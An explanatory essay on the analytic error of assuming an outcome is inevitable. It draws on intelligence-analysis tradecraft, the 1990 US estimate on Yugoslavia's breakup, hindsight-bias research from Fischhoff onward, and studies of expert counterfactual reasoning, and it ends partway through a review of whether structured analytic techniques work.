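# Assuming inevitability: the error of treating an outcome as bound to happen

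## What does it mean to assume that an outcome is inevitable?

Assuming inevitability is the error of treating an outcome as bound to happen and so ignoring the choices and alternative paths that could still change it. The name comes from intelligence analysis, the work of judging, usually for a government, what is happening in other countries and what is likely to happen next. Randolph Pherson, a former US intelligence analyst, includes it in his list of "intuitive traps", common practical mistakes that analysts make when they rely on intuition. A historian can make the same error about a revolution, or a manager about a failing project.

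Some outcomes are close to unavoidable, and an analyst who calls one of them unavoidable is not making a mistake. Accusing someone of assuming inevitability therefore requires a clear account of what a person making this error believes, and how that differs from making a confident and correct forecast.

### Traps and biases

Intelligence analysts work in conditions that encourage shortcuts. According to the foreword of Richards Heuer and Pherson's *Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2010), analysts are mostly asked what will happen next, their evidence is never complete, and an adversary may be hiding or faking part of it. As a remedy, Heuer, a long-serving CIA officer, and Pherson teach structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step methods that set out an analyst's reasoning so that others can check it. In a Key Assumptions Check, for instance, analysts write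 down the assumptions behind a judgment and question them. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, trace such methods to Heuer's earlier writings and say their purpose is to overcome or at least limit bias. The book's first edition covered about fifty techniques, and its third edition (2020) covers sixty-six.

*Cognitive Biases* (2024), by Switzerland's Federal Intelligence Service, defines a cognitive bias as a systematic and generally unconscious error in thinking that comes from the way people process stimuli and information. An intuitive trap is the practical mistake that results from such a bias. Pherson and Mary Boardman called the traps "manifestations of cognitive biases" in a 2017 paper, according to *Intuitive Traps*, a secondary account on The Mind Collection, a website about critical thinking.

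Several biases can lead an analyst into the trap of assuming inevitability. An analyst who writes that a certain government is bound to fall may have started from her predecessor's assessment and never moved far from it, which psychologists call anchoring. Her colleagues may all agree, with nobody willing to dissent (groupthink). Or she may be unable to picture the government surviving, an error that the Swiss handbook lists as failure of imagination. Having a name for the trap as well as for the biases is useful because a reviewer can question her claim without knowing which bias led to it.

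However, whether a mistake counts as a trap or a bias seems to depend partly on who draws up the list. Pherson and Boardman's list of traps includes "presuming patterns", the habit of seeing central planning behind unconnected events. The Swiss service includes nearly the same error among its eighteen cognitive biases, as "perceived centralised control".

The 2017 paper gives only a hint of how common this trap is. Pherson and Boardman polled nine experienced US national security analysts about which traps they met most often. According to The Mind Collection, the top five were projecting past experiences onto new cases, presuming patterns, incrementalism, favouring first-hand information, and the halo effect, in which one good or bad trait colours the judgment of a whole person. Assuming inevitability was not among them, but we can conclude little from its absence. With only nine respondents,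 one or two different answers could reorder the list. The poll also measured how often analysts notice a mistake, not how often they make it, and few people in an office will notice an assumption that everyone there shares.

Incrementalism means expecting change to be slow and gradual, and so being unprepared for a sudden transformation. It is a mistake about the pace of change, whereas assuming inevitability is a mistake about whether other outcomes are still possible. Someone who thinks a revolution is bound to come makes only the second mistake, but an analyst who takes for granted that a regime will last, changing a little each year, makes both. When people treat one outcome as inevitable, they also treat the alternatives as impossible. According to the Swiss handbook, foreign and security policy institutions around the world drew up no strategy for a Trump presidency before the 2016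 US election because hardly anyone expected one.

### Near-certainty and insensitivity to choice

The word "inevitable" combines the claim that an outcome is nearly certain with the claim that no available choice would change its probability much. The second claim needs its own evidence because it is about cause and effect, while the first is only a forecast.

A small calculation shows how far apart the two can be. Take an outcome that has a 95% chance of happening if nobody acts and a 60% chance if somebody does, and suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody acts. The forecast is the average of the two cases, weighted by how likely each case is:

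0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 60% = 85.5% + 6% = 91.5%

An analyst who reports a 91.5% probability is exactly right, yet acting would cut the risk from 95% to 60%. The forecast is high because action is unlikely, so it would be a bad mistake to conclude from it that action is useless.

In general, if *p*₀ is the probability without action, *p*₁ the probability with it, and *q* the chance that somebody acts, the forecast is (1 − *q*)*p*₀ + *q**p*₁, while the effect of acting is *p*₀ − *p*₁. When *q* is small, *p*₁ hardly enters the forecast at all. Here are three quite different situations, each with a 10% chance of action:

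| Chance if nobody acts | Chance if somebody acts | Forecast | Reduction from acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91.5% | 91.5% | 91.5% | none |
| 95% | 60% | 91.5% | 35 points |
| 100% | 15% | 91.5% | 85 points |

A reader who knows only the forecast cannot tell which row describes the world. Waiting to see what happens does little to help, because in all three situations the outcome happens about nine times in ten, and each time it does, the forecaster seems to have been right.

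An outcome can also be uncertain but beyond anyone's control. When a gambler tosses a fair coin, heads is not inevitable, but no honest way of tossing will make it more likely.

Forecasts about human affairs can also change the outcome, because people read them and respond. If the readers of the 91.5% forecast conclude that nothing can be done, the chance of action drops from 10% to zero and the probability of the outcome rises to 95%. If the forecast alarms them into acting, the probability falls to 60%. When an adviser's reader is the person who might act, it is more useful to give both probabilities, 95% without action and 60% with it, than to average over the reader's decision as if it were a random event.

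That pair is hard to estimate. The 35 points measure what action achieves only if action causes the drop. If people tend to step in only when a situation already looks hopeful, the cases with action will turn out better anyway, and a simple comparison will overstate what the action achieved. "No available choice" also doesn't specify who is choosing or what they would have to give up. One government may be unable to change an outcome that another could.

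A person can wrongly assume that an outcome is inevitable by overstating how likely it is, as when someone treats a 70% chance as a settled fact. A subtler mistake is to establish correctly that the outcome is nearly certain and then conclude, without further evidence, that choices make no difference.

### The 1990 estimate on Yugoslavia

A National Intelligence Estimate is a formal joint judgment by the US intelligence agencies, whose representatives review the draft line by line. In October 1990 the agencies completed one on Yugoslavia, a federation of six republics that the communist leader Josip Broz Tito had ruled until his death in 1980. In an earlier estimate, *National Intelligence Estimate 15-73* (1973), they had judged that the odds favoured the federation's survival even without Tito.

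The Director of Central Intelligence's *Yugoslavia Transformed* (NIE 15-90, 1990) forecast that Yugoslavia would cease to function as a federal state within one year and would probably dissolve within two. It said that economic reform would not stop the breakup and that Serbia would block the looser confederation that Slovenia and Croatia wanted. It also predicted a long armed uprising by Albanians in Kosovo and "intractable and bitter" ethnic violence, but considered a full-scale war between republics unlikely.

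They were nearly as blunt about outsiders. They wrote that the United States would have "little capacity to preserve Yugoslav unity" and that the Soviet Union would have only indirect influence. They also wrote that "The Europeans have some leverage, but they are not going to use it". In the calculation above, this means that *q* is small, but it leaves open what the leverage could have achieved.

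The drafters did consider alternatives. A box headed "An Unlikely Outcome" describes a possible compromise: unchanged borders, sovereign republics that recognised one another, one foreign ministry, one central bank, and a joint military command with authority over all forces only in wartime. They rated the chance of this as "very low", and wrote that only the Serbs could make such an arrangement possible and that it depended above all on the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic. They also did not think the country had been doomed from the start. Another box describes how Tito, in purging the republics' leaders from late 1971, removed the younger politicians who might have worked out a lasting compromise.

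The forecast was largely correct. Slovenia and Croatia declared independence in June 1991, and by the spring of 1992 the federation was gone. In *Unheeded Warning of War*, a study for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, Treverton and Miles (2015) judge the estimate remarkably accurate overall. They find that its main errors were predicting an uprising in Kosovo that did not break out and misjudging how quickly the country would descend into civil war. These errors were connected, because Kosovo tied down fewer Serbian forces than the analysts had assumed, which left Serbia freer to fight elsewhere. The drafters also said too little about Bosnia, although they had named it as the greatest threat of large-scale communal violence between Serbs and Croats.

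But the estimate had no apparent effect on policy. Most of the reasons Treverton and Miles give have little to do with its wording. Iraq had invaded Kuwait that August and the Soviet Union was breaking up, which left senior officials no attention for Yugoslavia. James Dobbins, then the acting head of European affairs at the State Department, recalled that a crisis still a year away seemed like something to deal with later. European governments had dismissed earlier American warnings, and they later told Washington that they regarded the Balkans as their own problem. Several of the most senior officials, including the national security adviser Brent Scowcroft, knew Yugoslavia well, and Treverton and Miles suggest that this made them slower to accept that the country would not survive.

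People on that side also assumed an outcome was inevitable. They thought Yugoslavia would muddle through because it always had. The first draft of the estimate had reached the same conclusion, on the ground that the Yugoslavs, and especially the army's officers, would not allow something as bad as collapse. Marten van Heuven, the intelligence officer who had commissioned the estimate, found this unpersuasive after a visit to Belgrade and gave the job to a new drafter. The final version expressed certainty about the opposite outcome, but it was better argued than the draft it replaced.

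One complaint, that the estimate contained no policy options, bears directly on the error of assuming inevitability. Dobbins would have liked it to show "pressure points" where the United States might engage; without them, he said, "You might as well send it straight to the outbox." Robert Hutchings, who handled European affairs on the National Security Council staff, wanted the bad news followed by scenarios for managing the dissolution. Van Heuven replied that adding such material would probably have destroyed the agencies' unanimity, and that judging what policy to adopt was not the estimate's function. He has a point about policy. But analysts can address what would happen if the Europeans used their leverage without recommending that they use it, because that is a factual question, even if the answer is uncertain.

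When the estimate came out, Warren Zimmermann, the US ambassador in Belgrade, disliked its "air of inevitability". He feared a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which the "bald assertion that nothing could be done" would discourage American efforts. This is the feedback from 91.5% to 95%. But his paraphrase goes further than the text. *Yugoslavia Transformed* said that outsiders could do little to preserve *unity*, not that they could do nothing about how the country broke up, and it named several things on which that might depend. It said Croatia's prospects of rising above its old chauvinism depended partly on how much contact it had with the European Community and on whether its government gave the Serb minority a satisfactory degree of autonomy. It also noted that a conflict could be the first test of the dispute-settlement machinery that European states were then planning. It did not consider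 how much difference outside pressure on any of these points would make.

The estimate was right that Yugoslavia would not survive, and its drafters' confidence was justified because they described the alternative and explained why it would fail. Their argument that outsiders could not save the federation is somewhat weaker, since it mixes inability with unwillingness. Treverton and Miles remark that during the Cold War neither superpower would have permitted the breakup, and that one or both might well have intervened militarily. In 1990 outside powers still had the means to intervene, but nobody thought saving the country was worthwhile. Richard Cheney, the defence secretary at the time, later said that Yugoslavia was not strategically vital enough to justify military intervention.

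The error was to conclude from "the federation cannot be saved" that "there is nothing to be done". Many readers drew that conclusion themselves, and the drafters made it easy by leaving the manner of the breakup largely unexamined. It is impossible to know whether a managed dissolution would have spared many lives. Robert Gates, who had studied the region and became director of central intelligence in 1991, remembered seeing almost no potential for an American solution. Hutchings thought it had been a mistake to hold off, at the Europeans' urging, until after Serbia's elections in December 1990. Both were recalling, years later, decisions they had taken part in. The agencies themselves took up the question of what could be done in April 1992, as war was spreading through Bosnia, in the Director of Central Intelligence's *A Broadening Balkan Crisis* (1992), whose full title ends with the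 words "Can It Be Managed?"

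## Why do past events look more inevitable than they were?

Readers of *Yugoslavia Transformed* today know that the federation broke up, which makes the estimate's forecast look more obvious than it was in 1990, when its first draft concluded that Yugoslavia would muddle through. Psychologists call this tendency hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, define it as seeing an event as more predictable once its outcome is known, and they count more than 800 papers on it. The research began with experiments that Baruch Fischhoff ran on Israeli students for his doctoral thesis.

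### Fischhoff's experiments

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), Fischhoff gave students a passage of about 150 words on the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkas (now usually Gurkhas) of Nepal. Some of its twelve facts favored the British and others favored the Gurkas. For example, the Gurkas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and the mountains suited their raids. The students then assigned probabilities, adding up to 100%, to four possible outcomes.

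One group read only the passage. Four other groups read the same passage with one more sentence, which reported one of the outcomes as what had really happened. Since only one outcome can be true, three of these groups received a false report. With about twenty students in each group, the average answers were:

| Outcome | Readers with no report | Readers who learned that it "happened" | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
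| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% | 23.4 points |
| Gurka victory | 21.3% | 38.4% | 17.1 points |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% | 15.7 points |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% | 14.7 points |

Fischhoff did the same with a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and with two psychotherapy cases. In all, the answers of 547 students gave him 24 comparisons like those in the table. In every one, students rated an outcome as more likely when it had been reported to them, whether the report was true or false. The average increase was 10.8 points. The British victory had the largest increase of the 24, so that example alone overstates the effect.

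He named the effect "creeping determinism", the tendency to see reported outcomes as having been *relatively* inevitable. Knowing the outcome made it seem more inevitable, but only 2.1% of the students who received a report gave the reported outcome a probability of 100%. Most of the others thought that events could have gone differently. Fischhoff illustrates this with a reader who puts the Gurkas' chances at 70% but thinks that the British "still might have pulled it off".

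The report also changed which facts seemed to matter. Fischhoff asked the students, who had no stake in the result, to rate the relevance of each fact in the twelve-sentence passage on a seven-point scale. One fact was that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. In a Hebrew-speaking sample, readers with no report rated this fact 4.28, those who believed the British had won rated it 5.78, and those who believed the Gurkas had won rated it 4.11. The remark that the campaign "was not glorious" showed the opposite pattern, rated 5.89 by those who believed in a Gurka victory and 4.61 by those who believed in a British one. Fischhoff quotes the historian R. H. Tawney, who accused his own profession of the same habit, "dragging into prominence the forces which have triumphed".

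In Experiment 2, Fischhoff gave 80 students the passages with a reported outcome and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. They still gave the reported outcome a higher probability than uninformed readers had in 13 of 16 comparisons, by 9.2 points on average. The British victory was an exception, at 29.8% against 29.4%, which Fischhoff attributed to sampling error. In Experiment 3, another 94 students guessed how students elsewhere, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Those who had been told an outcome guessed higher probabilities for it than those who had not in 14 of 16 comparisons, by 8.7 points on average.

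Fischhoff thought that people absorb the outcome into everything else they know about the event, so quickly and effortlessly that they don't notice. They may then reason backwards from the outcome and miss the alternatives, much as someone who solves a maze from the exit never sees the wrong turns. Roese and Vohs add that a good causal story makes the outcome seem more inevitable. Even thinking about alternatives can do this by supplying such a story. "If she had trained harder, she would have won" is a reminder that she could have won, but it also neatly explains her defeat.

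### Replications

Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated Fischhoff's Experiment 2 with 890 people and found an average effect of *d* = 0.60. This is the gap between the average answers of people who knew the outcome and people who didn't, divided by the typical spread of individual answers. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 73% of the people who don't.

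Seda and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Hindsight Bias*, ran the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. Pooling all their comparisons gave a *d* of 0.12, and the upper end of their confidence interval, 0.37, is well below the estimate from Chen and colleagues. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between the two results, but it is unclear what else does.

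There are also doubts about how far the effect extends. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* describes a 2026 survey by Hartmut Blank and colleagues of 351 researchers who were presenting posters at conferences. Whether the researchers had written down their predictions beforehand was unrelated to how expected they said their results were (*r* = −.01). If hindsight made researchers feel that they had expected their results all along, those without written predictions should have rated their results as more expected. Blank's team concluded that the bias is less general than had been thought. The survey relied on self-reports, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment.

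Fischhoff is more confident. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), he writes that researchers have since observed the bias in the laboratory and in many situations outside it, and that other disciplines have connected it with problems in medical diagnosis, patent evaluation and safety engineering. The effect seems well established, but its size clearly varies, so we can't assume that hindsight distorts the view of a particular war or revolution by the same 10.8 points.

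### "It had to happen" and "I knew it would"

Suppose an analyst gave a government a 30% chance of falling within a year, and it fell. She may later recall having said 50%. She may also think that the government had to fall, or that she could have seen it coming. Blank, Nestler and colleagues (2008), in *How many hindsight biases are there?*, argue that these are three different effects, which they call memory distortion, an impression of necessity and an impression of foreseeability. In three studies of political elections, people's memory distortions and impressions of foreseeability were essentially uncorrelated, and sometimes moved in opposite directions. A fourth study found a similar separation between memory distortion and the impression of necessity.

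Roese and Vohs connect the three more closely. In their view, someone who claims to have known that a thing would happen usually also claims that it had to happen. But someone can believe an event had to happen without claiming to have known it would. For example, a bridge with a hidden crack may have been bound to collapse even though nobody could have known. They concede that the evidence for their scheme is still sparse.

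Distinguishing inevitability from foreseeability helps explain how people talk about their own failures. According to Roese and Vohs, people who were in control when something went wrong tend to say that they could never have seen it coming. Their search for an explanation may also make the failure seem more inevitable. Both beliefs help excuse whoever was in charge. Bystanders have less to excuse and often claim more foresight. After Benjamin Netanyahu lost Israel's 1999 election, his disappointed supporters showed more hindsight bias than his opponents.

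None of this research deals directly with the other part of what "inevitable" means, that no available choice would have made much difference. Fischhoff asked how probable a British victory was, but not whether a different decision by the governor-general would have changed the result. Later researchers measured inevitability with statements such as "Under the given circumstances, no different outcome was possible". A person can agree with that and still believe that another choice would have led to a different outcome, because the circumstances include the choices people made.

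### Analysts, their customers and their overseers

In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), Heuer used these experiments to explain why people who work with intelligence reports disagree about how good the reports are. He argued that analysts overestimate the accuracy of their past judgments, that customers underestimate how much they have learned from a report, and that overseers, such as a congressional committee investigating a failure, think events were easier to foresee than they were.

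Writing for analysts, Heuer relied on a study by Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, 119 people estimated the probability of fifteen possible events on each trip, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. The researchers later asked them, without warning, to recall their estimates. After three to six months, 84% showed the bias, remembering higher probabilities than they had given for events they believed had happened.

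As evidence about customers, he cited experiments in which about 320 people answered questions taken from almanacs and encyclopedias. Some saw new questions with the correct answers already marked and had to say how they would have answered without that help. They overestimated how much they would have known on 19 of the 25 questions in one run and 20 in the other. A minister who finishes a briefing feeling that it contained nothing new may be making the same mistake.

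Overseers, like the readers Fischhoff told of an outcome, judge events knowing how they turned out. Heuer overstates the effect of this knowledge when he writes that it approximately doubles the outcome's perceived *probability*. In Fischhoff's data, it roughly doubled the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Four probabilities that add up to 100% average 25%, so a gain of 10.8 points raises the average to about 36%. An investigator with a bias of that size will be unfair to analysts, but won't see an unlikely outcome as certain.

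Nearly all of this evidence comes from people outside intelligence work. Heuer tried the memory experiment on several CIA analysts and admitted that conditions were poor and the results "not clear-cut". He found few suitable cases because CIA estimates seldom contained numerical probabilities. He expected the bias to be stronger in professionals whose careers depend on seeming accurate, which is plausible, but his small trial could not show it.

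Heuer was also pessimistic about recovering one's earlier state of mind. "Once the bell has rung, it cannot be unrung," he wrote. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022) gives some reason to doubt this. Participants judged an outcome first with hindsight and then as if they did not know it, and their probability estimates came back down. So people seem able to set aside at least some of what they know.

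### Is it irrational to learn from an outcome?

If a bridge falls down, engineers should raise their estimate of how weak it was, because the outcome is evidence. The philosopher Brian Hedden, in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019), argues that much of what psychologists call hindsight bias is sensible learning of this kind. Someone who reads a short summary of a case lacks some of the evidence the people involved had, and the outcome is a clue to what that evidence was. Even a reader who has all the evidence may be unsure how strongly it pointed to the outcome, and learning what happened is a reason to think it did so more strongly.

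A small example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose a reader of Fischhoff's passage thinks the facts gave the British either a 10% or a 40% chance of winning, and considers the two equally plausible. Her estimate is the average, 25%. Then she learns that the British won. A victory was four times as likely if the true figure was 40%, so she should now favour that figure by four to one:

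0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34%

She has raised her estimate by nine points without making a mistake, which is close to the average rise of 10.8 points that Fischhoff found. If her estimate is *m* and the variance of her uncertainty about the true figure is *v*, the outcome justifies a rise of *v*/*m*. To justify the rise for the British victory, from 33.8% to 57.2%, a reader would have to be much more uncertain, torn between about 6% and about 62%. That is a lot of uncertainty, but the passage was short and the war unfamiliar.

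Fischhoff anticipated part of this objection. He agreed that a judge who had seen four identical wars, two of them won by the Gurkas, could properly raise the 50% estimate after another Gurka victory, and that nobody can say what the correct probability was for a war that happened only once. But he replied that people do not realize the outcome has changed their view. In Experiments 2 and 3, he asked people who knew the outcome what uninformed readers would say. He could then compare their answers with what such readers did say, which the outcome could not have changed, whatever it revealed about the war.

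An outcome can be a clue to what people thought beforehand, as Hedden points out, because people's beliefs usually follow the evidence to some extent. In Fischhoff's experiments it gave no such clue, because he assigned the outcomes at random and most of them were false. The students couldn't have known that, so their errors in Experiment 3 could come partly from a reasonable inference that the design of the experiment had made unreliable.

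The study of Nixon's trips is harder to explain in this way, because the events were real. A person who has forgotten her forecast may reasonably use the outcome to reconstruct it. If she gives the outcome the right weight, her reconstructions will be right on average, both for events that happened and for events that didn't. The participants remembered their forecasts as higher than they had been for events that happened and lower for events that didn't, so they were giving the outcome too much weight. Hedden accepts that people can shift too far. *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias*, a reply to him, points out that psychologists in this field often already recognise his principles and use them in their explanations.

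Only part of the shift, then, should count as an error. Roese and Vohs distinguish that part by what people do with the knowledge. A doctor who sees a tumour on a new X-ray should use it to treat the patient, but she should not conclude that a colleague ought to have seen the tumour on an earlier X-ray that looked normal. Similarly, an investigator may learn from a coup that the government was weaker than everyone supposed, but this would not show that analysts could have known it beforehand.

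### From hindsight to forecasts

People who look back on an event and see it as inevitable misjudge the past. Fischhoff expects them to misjudge the future as well, because people use the past to test their ideas about how the world works. If they do not notice how often the past surprised them, they test those ideas too leniently and see little reason to change them. In his 2025 review, he describes the extreme case as "a seemingly surprise-free past portending a surprise-full future".

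The study of Nixon's trips shows how people can forget that they once thought an event unlikely. Many events that participants had called extremely unlikely or impossible did occur. But when they looked back, they believed that almost none of the events they remembered giving a low probability had happened.

Far fewer studies have tested whether hindsight bias makes people worse forecasters. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment on horse racing in which the researchers encouraged hindsight bias in some participants, who then became more confident about similar bets and more willing to make them. In another experiment, people watched a video about a couple and guessed which partner had been unfaithful. Those who were told they had guessed correctly then rated themselves as better judges of people in general. But the researchers only presumed that these participants felt they had known it all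 along, and a correct guess is at least slight evidence of skill. Investment bankers with more hindsight bias also earn less, but this is a correlation, and weaker bankers may both earn less and be more prone to the bias.

The closest thing to a direct test is Slovic and Fischhoff's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (1977). They asked people how likely the result of a scientific experiment was to repeat. People who believed the result had already occurred once gave higher chances than people who only supposed that it would. Both groups reasoned from the same first result, so learning from the outcome cannot easily explain the difference. Chen and colleagues repeated the study with 608 people and found an effect of *d* = 0.40.

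However, repeating a laboratory experiment is very different from forecasting the fall of a government. No participants in these studies judged how inevitable a past war or revolution had been and then forecast a similar one. The studies also measured confidence, which is not quite the same as assuming inevitability. A gambler who trusts her own judgment too much still knows that another horse can win.

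## Do experts fall into the trap, and what helps them out of it?

Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found that many professional observers of world politics resist the idea that a famous event could easily have gone another way, even though they know far more about wars and crises than Fischhoff's students knew about the Gurkas. They also found that changing the question can weaken this resistance, sometimes too much.

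### General laws and close calls

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. In a close-call counterfactual, a small change leads to a very different outcome. For instance, if the archduke's driver had not taken a wrong turn in Sarajevo in June 1914, there might have been no world war that summer.

Some experts explain events by a covering law, a general rule that makes a particular event look like one more instance of a pattern. One such law is that states band together against any country that threatens to dominate them, and another is that nuclear weapons deter their owners from fighting each other. Tetlock and Lebow found that the experts most committed to such laws, and those who strongly preferred settled explanations to open questions, were more likely to reject close calls that contradicted the laws.

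These findings are correlations, so they leave open which belief came first. An expert may play down the dangers of the Cold War because she believes in deterrence, or believe in deterrence because the Cold War ended without a nuclear exchange.

When told that history had nearly gone differently, the experts had three ways of defending their belief that the outcome was bound to happen. One such close call is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which some claim would have become a nuclear war if President Kennedy had followed the advisers who wanted to bomb the Soviet missile sites. A believer in deterrence can reject the starting point as unrealistic, because Kennedy was too cautious to take that advice. She can accept the air strike but deny that it would have led to nuclear war, because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would have backed down. Or she can accept that fighting would have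 broken out but add a second counterfactual, in which the first deaths frighten both governments into a ceasefire and nuclear war is still avoided.

Any of these replies may be correct. If deterrence is as strong as she thinks, the crisis was less dangerous than it looked and she is right to reject the scenario. The replies become suspect when she switches to another each time one becomes hard to defend, because then no scenario could count as evidence against her law.

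In *For Those Condemned to Study the Past*, Fischhoff compared two of the charts that stock analysts publish to show the price patterns that come before a rise or a fall. The lines were essentially identical until the final movement, so the pattern could not have predicted either one. Proverbs have the same weakness. "Haste makes waste" explains one failure, "he who hesitates is lost" explains the opposite one, and each sounds wise on its own. An expert who thinks a law made some outcome inevitable can ask herself which law she would have cited if the opposite had happened. If one comes to mind easily, she has less reason to think that the first law made the outcome inevitable.

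### Two questions about the same crisis

Whether an expert is right to reject a close call depends on how the world works, which is hard to establish. In their experiments, Tetlock and Lebow instead tested whether an expert's probabilities were consistent with each other, which can be checked without knowing how the world works.

Experts on the missile crisis judged when some form of peaceful ending became inevitable, and how likely such an ending had been on each earlier day. Their answers form a curve that climbs towards 100% as the crisis nears its end. They also judged when all more violent endings became impossible, and how likely violence had been until then, which gives a curve that falls towards zero. Since the crisis had to end either peacefully or violently, the two curves should add up to 100% on every day. When experts judged violence as a single category, the totals were only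 slightly above 100%.

Other experts had to unpack the violent endings, which means splitting them into specific scenarios and judging each one separately. They judged six kinds of violent ending, which differed in whether the fighting stayed in the Caribbean or spread, whether it killed more than a hundred people, and whether anyone used nuclear weapons. The probabilities of the six added up to much more than experts had given to violence as a whole. Considering so many ways the crisis could go wrong made peace seem less certain.

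Suppose an expert gives peace an 80% chance on a certain day and violence 20%. She then considers the six violent endings one at a time and gives each a modest-seeming 6%. Those add up to 36%, so with peace still at 80% her total is 116%. The total should be 100%, so her estimates can't all be right, whatever theory of deterrence she holds.

The experts' probabilities also added up to well over 100%. The same thing happened in an experiment about a much longer stretch of history, the rise of the West to world dominance. The alternatives there included a world dominated by a non-Western civilisation and a world dominated by none. Tetlock and Lebow concluded that the more effort experts put into exploring alternative worlds, the more they risk giving too much probability to too many of them.

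A total of 116% shows that some of the answers are too high, but not which ones. The expert may have overlooked several routes to war when she said 20%. She may also have been unwilling to give any vivid scenario less than a few per cent. Shrinking all her answers in proportion would put peace at 69% and violence at 31%, but this assumes that she exaggerated them all equally. Tetlock and Lebow advise asking both why the actual outcome happened and why the others did not, then adjusting the answers until they agree. People tend to see inevitability if they ask only the first question, and may conclude that almost anything could have happened if they ask only the second.

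### Explaining the outcome that did not happen

Slovic and Fischhoff tried a simpler way to reduce hindsight bias. They told people the result of a scientific experiment and asked them to explain how it could have had the opposite result. *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) reports that this reduced the bias but did not remove it. The successful replication by Chen and colleagues covered the bias but not this remedy.

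The number of explanations seems to matter. Munnich and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment by Lawrence Sanna and others that again used the war between the British and the Gurkas. People who had to list two thoughts about how the war might have ended differently then considered that alternative more likely, while those who had to list ten considered it less likely. Two thoughts come easily, but people who struggle to list ten may take the difficulty as a sign that the alternative was never realistic.

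This appears to contradict Tetlock and Lebow, whose experts found alternatives more likely after going through many of them. The results may differ because their experts received a ready-made list of categories, while Sanna's participants had to search their own memories. If so, a manager who wants an analyst to take other outcomes seriously should ask for two or three good ones, or have a colleague supply them, because telling the analyst to think harder could backfire.

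Munnich and colleagues also ran two experiments, with 112 online workers and 166 psychology students. Some participants learned the results of four psychological studies, some also received an explanation, and others received neither. The researchers expected the first two groups to find the results less surprising and more likely to repeat, but found little sign of this. One explanation they suggest is that every participant had to explain an alternative result before giving these ratings, which may have removed the bias. But because nobody skipped this step, the results don't show whether it removed the bias or there was no bias to begin with.

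In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*, Fischhoff reports that warning people about the bias has little effect and that changing how they think about past events is more promising. For an intelligence agency, a lecture on assuming inevitability is therefore probably not enough, and analysts need a procedure that makes them consider other outcomes.

### Four procedures for analysts

The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) describes twelve structured analytic techniques, four of which are particularly useful against this trap. The 1990 estimate on Yugoslavia can show how an analyst might use them.

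A Key Assumptions Check of the estimate would have included the assumption that European governments would not use their leverage. The analyst collects the evidence for and against each assumption, notes what information is missing, and works out what would follow if the assumption were wrong. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND report by Artner, Girven and Bruce, describes a CIA paper that did this for four assumptions behind a widely shared judgment. The CIA analysts also asked whether each assumption had once been correct but no longer was. This question is useful for any claim of inevitability, because people often keep repeating one after the conditions that justified it have changed.

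In What If? Analysis, as the online guide *What If?* explains, the analyst assumes that an unlikely event has already occurred and works backwards through the developments that could have produced it. She might suppose that it is 1993 and that Yugoslavia has broken up without a war in Bosnia. Perhaps the republics agreed on the rights of minorities before declaring independence, and perhaps European governments refused to recognise any republic that did not. Somebody would have had to decide each of these things, so the exercise draws attention to choices as well as to chance. However, it does not estimate how likely the event is. Artner and colleagues describe a What If? exercise by several US agencies that covered the possible triggers, timing and methods of a harmful event but deliberately left out its probability.

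An analyst using alternative futures develops several outcomes side by side, often by choosing two important uncertainties and combining the ways each could turn out. For example, Serbia either accepts a looser union or blocks it, and outside governments either apply pressure or stay away, which makes four possible futures. In one, Serbia blocks the looser union while outside governments apply heavy pressure, and the federation still breaks up, but perhaps less violently.

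Specialists disagree about whether to attach probabilities to such futures. Some argue that a reader who sees "10%" will stop reading, while others say policymakers need to know which future is most likely. Tetlock and Lebow's results give a reason to attach them, because an analyst who writes the numbers down will notice if they add up to more than 100%.

Indicators are observable events, such as troop movements or a republic's decision to print its own currency, that the analyst lists in advance and checks at regular intervals to see which future is approaching. She has to say beforehand what would change her mind, which makes it harder to explain every later development as further proof that she was right. Artner and colleagues caution that analysts draw their indicators from past cases, which may give no sign of a new kind of break. They also found that most of the scenario papers in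 one of their samples had no concrete indicators, so readers could not tell which scenario was becoming more likely.

### Do the procedures work?

Official guidance has expressed more confidence in these methods than the evidence supports. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), a companion to the CIA's, calls such techniques "the best first line of defense" against common cognitive biases, if analysts combine them with critical thinking. It also promises that the more techniques analysts use, the more confidence they will have in their assessments. Because overconfidence is often the problem, this is an odd promise to make without evidence that accuracy also improves.

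Heuer and Pherson argued more carefully that a technique has "face validity" if it addresses a known weakness in human thinking and seems to succeed. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) sets a higher standard, under which a method should also be tested in conditions as close as possible to those analysts work in.

Few studies have come near that standard. Artner and colleagues reviewed the earlier ones and found mixed results:

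- In experiments that the Joint Military Intelligence College published in 2000, structured testing of hypotheses made military analysts markedly more accurate in one trial and had little effect in another.
- A 2004 experiment by the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that works for the US government, tested a technique in which analysts compare all the evidence with several competing explanations. It reduced the tendency to favour evidence for one's own view, but only among people with no professional background in intelligence.
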